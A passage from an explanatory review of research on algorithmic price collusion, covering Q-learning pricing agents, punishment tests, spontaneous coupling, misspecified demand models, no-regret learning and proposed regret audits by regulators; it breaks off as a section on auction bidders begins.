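| **1 (forced cut)** | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| **2 (first free choice)** | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cut raises the agent's profit by 0.03 in the first period and lowers it by about 0.07 in the second. Prices then recover, usually within five to seven periods of the cut, and the agent keeps losing profit until they do. A forced cut reduced the agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

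In the second period, the agent that made the cut keeps its own price low, even though its rival has just charged 1.78. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent anticipates the punishment. The rival drops to about 1.54 however small the cut was, so after a cut to 1.74, both agents charge well below 1.74 in the next period. They argue that this overshooting makes sense as a punishment but would be unlikely if the pair were simply drifting back to its resting point. Across training settings, larger price reductions by the rival went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

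None of the agents learned a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that an exploring agent would eventually set one off by accident, and both agents would then keep prices low until they both happened to try higher ones. The trained agents could resume cooperation after almost any disturbance. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to their usual path from each of the 225 states.

### Taking turns, and seeing less

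Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, because real sellers rarely change prices at exactly the same moment. Their products were identical, so the cheaper firm served the whole market, and each agent saw only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above a competitive benchmark and neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of these runs, the agents charged the monopoly price. In those runs, forcing a price cut started a round of undercutting that ended when the price jumped back to the monopoly level. The jump came at different times in different runs, so the average price across runs appears to recover gradually, although it did not do so in any single run.

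Klein calculated each agent's best reply exactly, so this result is stronger evidence of deterrence than a single forced price cut. But it depended on the small number of prices. With 25 prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Instead, the agents undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. The same agent always bore the cost of raising the price. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark.

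All these agents could see exactly what their rival had charged. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), by the same four economists as the original experiment, adapts Green and Porter's cartel model, in which a low market price can result from cheating by a rival or from weak demand. Q-learners with enough time to learn still colluded, and price wars of limited length followed both deviations and bad demand shocks.

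### Price wars without punishment

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. They constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Both firms charge the competitive price after firm 1 alone has undercut, and the monopoly price in every other case.

Suppose an experimenter forces firm 1 to undercut once. Both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the monopoly price. With the profits given earlier for this two-price market, firm 1 earns 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.223 = 0.580 over the two periods, compared with 0.658 if it had not undercut. Although this looks just like a successful punishment, firm 1 would never react if firm 2 undercut. Firm 2 could therefore earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.337 by undercutting in every period,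 and it charges the monopoly price only because it has not learned this.

Forcing firm 2 to undercut would expose this pair's weakness, and the example doesn't show how often training produces such pairs. To find out, Den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learners in the two-price market. About 41 per cent of the pairs learned win-stay lose-shift, 2.4 per cent learned grim triggers and 3.6 per cent always charged the low price. The remaining 53 per cent or so learned strategies that were not in equilibrium. Since both agents charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, many of the high prices must have come from pairs not in a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues don't claim that the same share would apply with 15 prices.

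Epivent and Lambin studied forced price rises in the market with 15 prices and found, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report, that a rise provokes the same price war as a cut. In theory, punishing a rival for raising its price can be part of an equilibrium, because a strategy may punish any departure from the usual price. But Epivent and Lambin know of no human cartel that has done this.

A simpler explanation is that an agent charges low prices in almost every state except those on the path that it and its rival normally follow. Calvano and colleagues note that the learned strategies, when averaged across sessions, give nearly the same, fairly competitive prices in all states. Any disturbance, whatever its cause, then leads to lower prices. The agents may have learned these prices early in training, when their rivals still chose mostly at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the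 best price against a random rival is about 1.58, close to the level to which agents drop after a disturbance. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why the agents' reaction hardly depends on the size or direction of the price change.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), each agent sees only its own last price, not its rival's. The agents still learned to charge prices above the competitive level, and an agent that departed from its usual price then punished itself through its own later prices. This self-punishment can't deter an agent that understands the situation, because the most profitable response to a rival that never reacts is to undercut it in every period. Courthoud wanted to show that regulators could not prevent collusive-looking prices just by banning programs that use rivals' past prices as an input. The experiment also shows that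 profits can fall after a price cut without any reaction from the other firm.

*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, a later paper by the team behind the 2020 experiment, addresses the general worry that high prices may come from poor learning. It separates prices sustained by punishment from prices that stay high because the agents haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the team counts the prices of its 2020 agents as genuine collusion because the agents respond to forced cuts and their profits depend on δ. The team's example of spurious collusion is a pair of agents that start with unrealistically high estimates. This reply works only if the forced-cut test can distinguish genuine from spurious collusion.

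### Stable prices and enforced prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each. They then switched off learning and exploration, so that each agent followed its list of 225 prices. The average price index was 0.67. After a forced one-period undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their usual path in 1,006. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. The pattern was therefore nearly universal, which answers the objection by Den Boer and colleagues that the published averages might hide many sessions with quite different patterns.

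An agent could deviate in ways other than cutting its price for one period and then returning to its old strategy. It may do better by undercutting repeatedly, or by choosing whatever price the rival's reaction makes profitable. Once the rival's list of prices is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states, and dynamic programming gives its exact best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that switching to it would have increased discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

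They also traced where prices would go from every possible starting point. When learning is off, the current pair of prices fully determines the next, so prices must eventually settle at one fixed pair or repeat in a cycle. That fixed pair or cycle is called an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin. Of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, 914 (89 per cent) had only one attractor, whose basin contained all 225 starting points. Prices in these pairs return to the usual path after any disturbance because every starting point leads there. Pairs of sellers with random tables had 3.4 attractors on average, so training did make the usual path more stable.

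A price path is stable if prices return to it while both agents follow their existing strategies, and enforced if neither agent could profit by changing its strategy to leave the path. Win-stay lose-shift shows that a path can be stable without being enforced. Two players who use it return to mutual cooperation from all four states of the prisoner's dilemma, so mutual cooperation is the only attractor. Essentially the same strategy leads back to cooperation by the same route in Werner's two-firm market, but because the payoffs differ, it deters undercutting there and does not deter defection in the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

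The single attractor therefore removes one argument that the sellers punish price cuts, but it does not rule punishment out. Recovery after a price cut is no longer evidence of a reaction designed to deter it. Overshooting is also weak evidence, since a list of 225 separate entries can send prices almost anywhere on their way back to the attractor. The best-reply calculation does count against enforcement, because in nearly every pair at least one agent could have earned more by leaving the path for good.

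This is difficult to reconcile with the original article. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions both agents were playing best replies along their usual path, and that the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this calculation considered only a single change of price, after which the agent returns to its learned strategy. The 2020 article is not entirely clear on this. It describes a comparison with the optimal reply to the rival's strategy, which sounds like the full test, but it also mentions solving a system of linear equations, which fits the single-change test. If Calvano and colleagues did calculate full best replies, the two sets of results contradict each other.

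Differences in training explain some of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed time, with prices reset to a random state every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs without resets until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in all five, but the best deviation gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few for a reliable average, and a fair number of properly trained pairs could still reach equilibrium.

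The best-reply calculations also assume that an agent knows its rival's complete strategy and that the rival has stopped learning, neither of which is likely in a real market. An agent may not need to know the strategy, though. Courthoud held one agent's strategy fixed and retrained the other. When the two had been colluding, the retrained agent learned by trial and error to exploit its rival, but retraining brought no improvement when they had been pricing competitively. Courthoud proposes using this difference to detect collusion, and describes a version of the test that needs only one firm's recent data. The original agents most likely missed these opportunities because, as exploration fades, they visit fewer states away from their usual path, and what they know about the rest becomes out of date.

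It matters little to buyers whether high prices are merely stable or enforced by punishment. Before the forced cuts, the pairs trained by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso charged 1.775 on average. If both sellers charge that price, consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay) is 38 per cent below its competitive level under the logit formula. Buyers lose 0.27 per period, measured in the same units as profit. The two sellers together gain 0.20, and the rest is lost because some sales no longer take place.

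### Meeting a new partner

Calvano and colleagues also paired trained agents with agents from other sessions, stopping exploration but letting them continue to learn. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so the agents' ability to coordinate depended almost entirely on their original partners. Profits then recovered to somewhat below their earlier level, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time.

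The recovery shows that agents can relearn high prices with a new partner, but not whether the strategies they had already learned work with one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn repeated the exercise with learning off, in a version of the market with 20 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices in this test fell to the competitive level on average, even though the training sessions had differed only in their random numbers. Eschenbaum and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of something more general. When they let each agent see only its own last price, prices stayed high after the change of partner. That fits Courthoud's result, since an agent that ignores its rival will behave the same way with any rival.

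Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on their own agents. Across 2,000 new pairings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138, so being used to different prices does not explain the drop. The agents also failed to cooperate with a scripted opponent that played a grim trigger and started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of them undercut it and so triggered permanent punishment.

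These failures are weaker evidence against punishment than they may seem, because two agents can each have learned a strategy that deters its own partner and still misread an unfamiliar rival's moves. The agents had also never met a grim trigger during training. The results do show that a Q-learner in this market doesn't learn a general way to collude that works with other rivals.

A regulator might therefore lower prices by disrupting established pairs, for example by encouraging new firms to enter, but only until the agents adjusted. With learning switched off, a change of partner removed four-fifths of the price increase. When the agents in the 2020 experiment could learn, they returned to charging high prices within tens of thousands of periods.

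### Training time and deep reinforcement learning

These agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to train, which would take several years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this but note that profits begin to rise long before training ends.

Den Boer and colleagues make a sharper objection, that the agents' discounted profit depends on which prices the experimenter allows. With δ = 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 per cent of a firm's discounted profit, and until then the agents choose almost every price at random. The grid in the 2020 experiment lies mostly above the competitive price, so random pricing earns 0.280 per period, compared with 0.223 in the competitive equilibrium. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 0.172.

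A higher discount factor δ gives the distant future more weight, but Q-learning works badly when δ is close to 1. Den Boer and colleagues note that a δ of 0.9999 would suit a seller that changes its price daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 per cent. At that rate, a δ of 0.95 corresponds to one price change about every 17 months, and 400,000 such periods would last more than half a million years. More frequent price changes shorten that time but push δ towards 1. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations, the profit index declined as δ approached 1, and collusive equilibria disappeared in the two-price market.

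A rival can also take advantage of a Q-learner's slow learning. Den Boer and colleagues let a Q-learner compete with Exp3, a simple method that chooses prices more often if they have earned more in the past. They used a version of the profit index based on discounted profit from the start of training. At δ = 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49. When Exp3 replaced one of them, Exp3 scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner 0.26. At δ = 0.95 the choice of method made hardly any difference, because little learning happens before discounting makes later profits negligible. A firm with a long horizon would therefore have reason to abandon Q-learning even if its rival kept using it.

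Firms could avoid the delay by training their agents in a simulation before the agents set real prices. Calvano and colleagues see some promise in this, since their agents adapted to new partners much faster than they had learned initially. But a simulation has to include customers, and den Boer and colleagues object that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them.

Collusion also seems to need much more training when agents can choose from many prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 100 but kept training at two million periods, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.24 and the pairs became almost identical. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, the best price against a random rival, so these agents may have learned little beyond their starting estimates. Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until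 the strategies settled and report a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, equivalent to a price index of about 0.5.

Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each price, so an agent that learns what happens at a price of 1.70 learns nothing about 1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which adjusts its estimates for similar prices together. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, found that agents using such networks came to collude much faster than ordinary Q-learners.

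Other studies found that more capable methods weakened collusion. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2022) found that more sophisticated algorithms defected to competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) found more collusion among tabular methods than among those using neural networks. Proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, was less prone to collusion than the other neural-network methods tested.

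High prices don't always require long training, but faster learning doesn't reliably produce them. The experiments with tabular Q-learning can't show whether deep agents that charge high prices would punish a rival for undercutting them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that their argument about attractors relies on a finite list of states and doesn't carry over to neural networks, but their tests with forced price rises and unfamiliar partners would also work on deep agents.

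## Learners that cannot punish and still reach high prices

The agents of Calvano and colleagues priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices. Other agents that cannot punish have still reached prices far above the competitive level, in some cases the joint-monopoly price. Most of them misjudge what they would earn by undercutting, but in one case neither seller is making a mistake.

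### Two learners that fall into step

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learners that store only two estimates, the value of cooperating and the value of defecting. The agents explore with a fixed probability ε, and after each round they update only the estimate for the action they took.

This example uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.15, and agents that care only about the current round. Agents A and B have been cooperating for some time, and both value cooperating at 2.90 and defecting at 2.60. In round 1, A happens to try defecting. The table shows each agent's estimates after every round, with the estimate for cooperation first.

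| Round | A's move | B's move | A's estimates | B's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | | | 2.90 / 2.60 | 2.90 / 2.60 |
| **1** | Defect (at random) | Cooperate | 2.90 / 2.96 | 2.47 / 2.60 |
| **2** | Defect | Defect | 2.90 / 2.67 | 2.47 / 2.36 |
| **3** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2.92 / 2.67 | 2.55 / 2.36 |

A earns 5 from its experiment, which raises its estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating. B earns 0 in the same round, so its estimate for cooperating falls below its estimate for defecting. Both agents then defect, earn 1 each, and lower their estimates for defecting. A has not cooperated since the start, so its estimate for cooperating is still 2.90. Both agents return to cooperation together.

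Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents tend to cooperate at the same time, earning 3 each, and to defect at the same time, earning 1 each. Cooperation therefore looks better to each agent, although defection earns more whatever the other agent does. Neither agent has any record of what the other did, though to an observer round 2 would look like a brief punishment followed by forgiveness.

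In their own version of the dilemma, two players each decide whether to keep two dollars or put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With ε at 0.1, simulated agents learned to defect when g was low. When g was high they went through irregular cycles, cooperating most of the time. By replacing the random updates with their averages, Banchio and Mantegazza showed that agents with identical starting estimates can keep cooperating only if

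ε < 1 − √((2 − g) / g).

At g = 1.8 the limit for ε is about two-thirds, which is far more exploration than researchers normally use. With ε at 0.1, their formula for the time spent cooperating gives 99 per cent at g = 1.8 and 86 per cent at g = 1.2. The same method applied to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives a limit of about 0.35, and agents with ε at 0.1 would prefer to cooperate about 94 per cent of the time.

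The discount factor does not appear in this condition. An agent without memory expects the same future whichever action it takes now, so patience gives it no reason to cooperate, whereas trigger strategies depend on patience. The starting estimates do matter, and some lead to permanent defection even below the limit. Agents that start with different estimates behave chaotically. Banchio and Mantegazza rely on simulations for this case, and the share of cooperation in them stays close to the formula's value.

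Abada and Lambin also found that their learners reached supra-competitive prices when their ability to explore was limited, but not when they could explore fully. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes these learners as storing too little information to make threats. *Collusion by Mistake*, Abada and Lambin's later theoretical paper with Tchakarov, supports the finding about exploration. The sellers' mistake is failing to find a more profitable price that is available to them.

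### Learning from actions not taken

Coupling depends on each agent updating only its estimate for the action it took. Suppose instead that both agents in the example update both estimates after every round, using what each action would have earned against the rival's actual move. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the rival cooperates, and 1 more if it defects. The estimate for defecting minus the estimate for cooperating therefore moves 15 per cent of the way towards 2 or 1 in every round. This gap starts at −0.30. After round 1 it is about 0.05 for A and −0.11 for B, and after round 2 it is positive for both agents, whatever they do. It then stays positive, so both settle on defection.

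*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares two kinds of updating in a simulated market. Asynchronous agents learn only from the price they charged, while synchronous agents also work out what other prices would have earned. Synchronous updating can lead to competitive prices, and asynchronous updating to prices close to the monopoly level. Adding some simple economic reasoning to the asynchronous agents changed their prices significantly.

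Banchio and Mantegazza explain this result with a market that has only two prices, 0.50 and 2. Buyers purchase 3 − p units from the cheaper seller, where p is the lower price, and sellers have no costs. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. A seller that charges 0.50 while the other charges 2 earns 1.25. Asynchronous sellers that start with a high enough estimate of the value of charging 2 can keep doing so indefinitely, while synchronous sellers always end at 0.50. When both charge 2 instead of 0.50, their combined profit is 0.75 higher and consumer surplus is 2.625 lower (0.5 instead of 3.125).

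Their proof extends to the full market of Asker and colleagues, in which sellers have a unit cost of 2, buyers will pay up to 10, and there are 100 possible prices. If the sellers update all prices at the same speed and explore only a little, they end at one of two equilibrium prices, 2.03 or 2.13.

To update in this way, a seller has to know what it would have earned at prices it did not charge. It can often look up its rival's price, but it also needs to know how many customers it would have had at a different price. In an auction, the organiser can supply some of this information by publishing bids. A shop has to estimate it, and using the estimate can lead to high prices in another way.

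### Price experiments that coincide

Many pricing programs treat their seller as a monopolist and regard the effects of rivals' prices as random noise in demand. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, tested a standard program of this type, the upper confidence bound method. For each price, it adds a bonus to the average profit so far:

index = average profit + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of periods and n is how often the seller has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest index. The bonus makes the program try prices that it has rarely used, without any random choice except to break ties. The main simulations used a refined version of this formula.

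The market had two sellers with no costs. Each seller's sales were 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, so the competitive price was 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price was 0.80. Hansen and colleagues ran the programs for two million periods and varied the amount of random noise in profits. Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.40 in the noisiest markets and from 0.80 in the least noisy ones.

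When there is little noise, two identical programs observe almost the same profits, calculate almost the same indices and try the same prices at the same time. In the markets with the least noise, the sellers' final prices were within one cent of each other in 69 per cent of simulations, compared with 3 per cent in the markets with the most. If both sellers always charge the same price p, each earns p × (0.48 − 0.3p), which reaches its maximum of 0.192 at a price of 0.80. If only one seller cut its price to about 0.53, it would earn 0.256, but neither ever observes this profit because both try 0.53 at the same time.

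Two further tests by Hansen and colleagues support this explanation. At every noise level, prices stayed competitive when the programs chose a random price in one period out of a hundred, and reached the monopoly level when one seller immediately copied the other's price.

Banchio and Mantegazza's agents also explored at random and still cooperated, but their setup differed from the first of these tests. Their agents had two actions instead of 91 prices, and gave recent payoffs a fixed weight instead of averaging all past profits. Random exploration prevents the agents from trying the same price at the same time, but does not always prevent their estimates from moving together.

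### Demand models that leave out the rival

A more common approach to pricing is to fit a demand curve to past sales and charge the price that looks most profitable on that curve. Suppose a firm with no costs sells a − b × (its own price) + c × (its rival's price) units, but fits a line that includes only its own price. If the rival's price tended to rise by ρ when the firm's price rose by 1, the fitted slope will be −(b − cρ) instead of −b. The rival's price increases brought the firm extra customers, so the line understates how many customers the firm would lose by raising its price alone.

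On a line with slope −s, revenue is highest where sales equal s × p. If both firms settle at the same price p, each sells a − (b − c)p. Setting this equal to (b − cρ)p gives

p = a / (2b − c − cρ).

This price equals the competitive price when ρ = 0 and the joint-monopoly price when ρ = 1. In Hansen and colleagues' market, a ρ of 0.5 would give a price of 0.53. Firms that leave their rival out of their models therefore overcharge only if the firms' past prices moved together.

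Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that prices can start to move together even when firms experiment independently. Each firm first charges random prices around some average, then repeatedly fits its demand line and charges the price that looks best. If both firms experimented below the competitive price, the best price on each firm's line will be higher, so both raise their prices at about the same time. This makes the two firms' prices positively correlated in their data, so demand looks less sensitive to price and both firms raise prices further. Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation persists.

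An exact result is known for firms that all experiment around the same average price s, as the random variation becomes very small and the time horizon very long. Prices converge to the monopoly price if s is above it or, surprisingly, if s is below the competitive price. If s lies between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices stay at s, because any shared move downwards immediately makes demand look less sensitive to price.

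In general, the firms have to experiment at similar prices on the same side of the competitive price. The further their average prices are from it, the more those averages can differ. For two firms, this condition covers at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average prices. Firms that start outside that region end up with prices inside it or on its edge, so they may meet the condition if they experiment again around their new prices. Baek and colleagues also ran simulations based on estimates of rental demand in Greater Boston, with different products and a nonlinear demand formula. High prices still appeared, and fairly quickly. These simulations treat observed rents as the competitive benchmark, so they don't show whether Boston's rents are already too high.

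*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion because it lets sellers choose their demand model. The paper calls a seller oblivious if its model leaves out rivals' prices and informed if it includes them. Wu and Zeevi first had two oblivious sellers reduce their exploration over time on a schedule that suits a monopolist. In three runs with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level, near the monopoly level and in between. If oblivious sellers instead keep exploring at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments continue to cost them revenue.

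An informed seller learns the true demand function and avoids this cost. Wu and Zeevi show that being informed earns more in the long run whichever model the rival uses, and that prices become competitive once all sellers are informed. High prices that result from sellers leaving rivals' prices out of their models are therefore fragile if sellers can observe those prices and are willing to revise their models. This is less reassuring in markets where rivals' prices are costly or impossible to collect.

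### No-regret learning

One way to rule out such errors is to require that an agent do about as well as it would have done with any fixed price against the same rival prices. A no-regret algorithm meets this standard in the long run. Whatever its rivals do, its average regret per round, meaning its shortfall against the best fixed price, falls to zero or below.

Such algorithms are easy to write. The multiplicative weights method gives each price a weight that grows exponentially with the total profit that price would have earned so far, and chooses prices with probabilities proportional to their weights. Follow the perturbed leader adds a random amount to each price's total and picks the price with the highest result. Both require the profit that every price would have earned, as do the synchronous agents of Asker and colleagues. Randomness is essential because an opponent that can predict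 every move can always make the chosen price a bad one.

The guarantee takes effect quickly compared with how long Q-learners take to train. According to Hartline, a seller that uses multiplicative weights with k prices for n rounds has a regret per round of at most 2√((ln k)/n) times the highest possible profit. With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3 per cent of that profit.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price with another wherever it occurred, for example by charging 1.60 every time it charged 1.80. Each price can have its own replacement. An algorithm with no swap regret also has no ordinary regret, but the reverse is not always true.

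### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a market with one buyer who always buys from the cheaper seller and will pay at most 1. Sellers have no costs, so the competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. The first seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The second, the optimiser, then looks for a profitable pricing strategy against it. The optimiser may draw its price from the same probability distribution in every round, without reacting to the learner.

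Suppose the optimiser draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The no-regret learner is guaranteed to find this price, where it earns 0.25 per round on average. The optimiser makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, which earns it 0.125 per round on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing, because the optimiser's frequent high prices make it profitable for the learner to charge a high price too.

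The optimiser can do much better with other probabilities. Suppose it charges p or more with probability 0.37/p for every price p between 0.37 and 1, so that it charges the full price of 1 about 37 per cent of the time. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range, and making the highest price slightly more likely is enough to get the learner to charge almost 1. The optimiser undercuts the learner in the other 63 per cent of rounds and also earns an average of 0.37 across all rounds. Each seller receives 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of monopoly revenue, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average.

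The optimiser cannot threaten anyone, because it never reacts. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner's algorithm has no swap regret, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm, even one that makes threats. This challenges the view that high prices must come from either punishment or poor optimisation.

The general theorem covers every no-regret learner and every optimiser that earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random. It guarantees both sellers a fixed fraction of monopoly revenue however finely prices are divided, but the proven fraction is small, below 1 per cent for the optimiser. The price of 0.74 comes from numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices. The theorem extends to markets where some customers choose the more expensive seller, provided that most customers respond strongly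 to price, but not to markets where customers can decline to buy. Because the theorem assumes that the buyer always buys, total sales are fixed and the buyer loses exactly what the two sellers gain.

### Which learners compete

When both sellers use ordinary no-regret algorithms, prices usually fall. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ran multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader in the type of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Both algorithms converged to the competitive price.

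Low regret alone does not explain this. In the market with a single buyer, suppose both sellers charge the same price as each other in every round, and this shared price varies with the probabilities the optimiser used above. They split the sales, so each earns 0.37, half of 0.74. A seller that had charged any fixed price instead would have won only when the shared price was higher, and would have earned at most 0.37. Both sellers therefore have zero regret, and the buyer still pays 0.74. Two programs that followed such a schedule, each switching to multiplicative weights if the other departed from it, would both count as no-regret algorithms.

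Nisan and Zerah prove a stronger result for the smoother logit demand formula. If customers must always buy something, there are no-regret agents that reach arbitrarily high prices against each other, even though the competitive price is finite. The result does not show that standard programs would behave this way.

The competitive algorithms all tend to abandon dominated prices. A price is dominated if one particular alternative would have earned more in all but a small fraction δ of past rounds. Nisan and Zerah call agents that abandon such prices domination-avoiding. For a small enough δ, these agents almost never charge a dominated price in the long run.

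In the market of Calvano and colleagues, this property eliminates prices step by step. The highest price on their grid is about 1.97, and the best reply to a rival charging it is about 1.68. The best reply to any lower price is below 1.68, so every price above 1.68 does worse than 1.68 whatever the rival charges. Once both sellers have abandoned those prices, the best reply to the highest remaining one is about 1.56. The next steps give 1.51 and 1.49, and the sequence approaches the competitive price of 1.473. A similar process eliminates prices that are too low.

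Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding sellers end up within two grid steps of the competitive price in nearly all periods. On the grid Calvano and colleagues used, two steps is about 0.08. Domination-avoiding algorithms include both algorithms in their simulations, every algorithm with no swap regret, and Exp3, which observes only its own profits but gives extra weight to the results of prices it rarely tries. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues had already shown that many standard no-regret algorithms converge to competitive prices in the market where the cheaper seller makes every sale.

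An agent with memory can still belong to this class. A seller could run a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each pair of previous prices and would still compete. According to Nisan and Zerah, the theorem does not apply to Q-learners because they value future profits, so they can keep charging a price that earns less now if undercutting would lower their profits later. That can't be the whole explanation, since the coupled learners of Banchio and Mantegazza cooperate even when they ignore the future. They keep choosing a dominated action because they don't learn what the alternative would have earned.

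The theorem applies only when both sellers belong to the class. The optimiser of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues does not belong to it, because it keeps charging 1 in more than a third of rounds even though a slightly lower price would almost always have earned more.

### Auditing regret

These results suggest a test that regulators could use without finding a message or a threat. In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed checking sellers for swap regret. If both sellers in a two-firm market have vanishing swap regret, average prices must be competitive. Quanta Magazine reports that Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret, and that the check does not require access to a program's code. The check uses the data that a seller's program generates in the market, but it also needs an estimate of what other prices would have earned.

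A regret audit would catch several kinds of sellers that a search for communication would miss. In Hansen and colleagues' study, sellers that both charge 0.80 each forgo 0.064 per period, a third of their profit, by not undercutting. The optimiser facing a no-regret learner has a regret of about 0.6 per round, because a fixed price just below the learner's would have earned it almost 1 per round.

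The audit can also pass sellers in markets where prices are high. If a regulator examined only the learner in that market, it would find no regret even though the buyer pays 0.74. A test for ordinary regret would also clear the two sellers with the shared varying price and the agents in Nisan and Zerah's counterexample. A test for swap regret would catch those two sellers, since each could have doubled its revenue by slightly undercutting whatever price they were both charging.

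An audit also depends on accurate information about costs and demand, so firms could pass it by overstating their costs. If both firms in the market studied by Calvano and colleagues convinced an auditor that each unit cost 1.53 instead of 1, the joint-monopoly price would appear to be the competitive price, and neither firm would show any regret.

Hartline accepts that his proposal would not prevent every bad outcome when such algorithms compete with people. But he does not consider the case with the optimiser collusion, because he thinks collusion takes two sides and each must be able to avoid it. Aaron Roth, one of the five researchers behind that result, objects to treating regret as an offence. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told the magazine, adding that this has not been illegal. A shop that sets its prices once and ignores its rivals could fail the audit without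 trying to influence anyone.

Some legislators have tried to stop pricing programs from exchanging information, even implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules, including recent laws in California and New York, would also rule out programs that compete properly.

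In a correlated equilibrium, players' moves may be linked, but no player could gain by systematically replacing one action with another. Such an equilibrium is information-value-free if no player earns more from it than from its best fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition because the players move independently, so one player's move gives no information about another's. For any algorithm with no swap regret and any opponent from a broad class of gradual learners, Hartline and colleagues construct games in which play never comes close to an information-value-free equilibrium. The agents' moves stay correlated and at least one agent profits from the correlation, even though neither algorithm was designed to communicate.

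This proof is weaker evidence about pricing than the general argument suggests. It relies on particular constructed games, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that some learners reach Nash equilibrium in standard price competition. By Nisan and Zerah's theorem, a broad class of learners comes close to the competitive price in the logit market, where a rival's moves reveal almost nothing of value. A ban on implicit information exchange might therefore exclude fewer competitive programs in such a market. The ban would also not stop the optimiser that draws its prices at random, because that optimiser uses no information about its rival.

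## Learning bidders in auctions and learning traders in financial markets

Learning programs also bid for advertising space and trade securities. When they cooperate, the seller of the space or the investors on the other side of the trades lose out. Whether the agents compete depends largely on the market's rules, because these determine what each agent pays and what it learns afterwards.

### First-price and second-price auctions

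The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Suppose bidders A and B each value an advertising slot at 1, and B bids 0.30. The table shows A's profit from four bids. A tie goes to either bidder with equal probability, so the row for a bid of 0.30 gives A's average profit.

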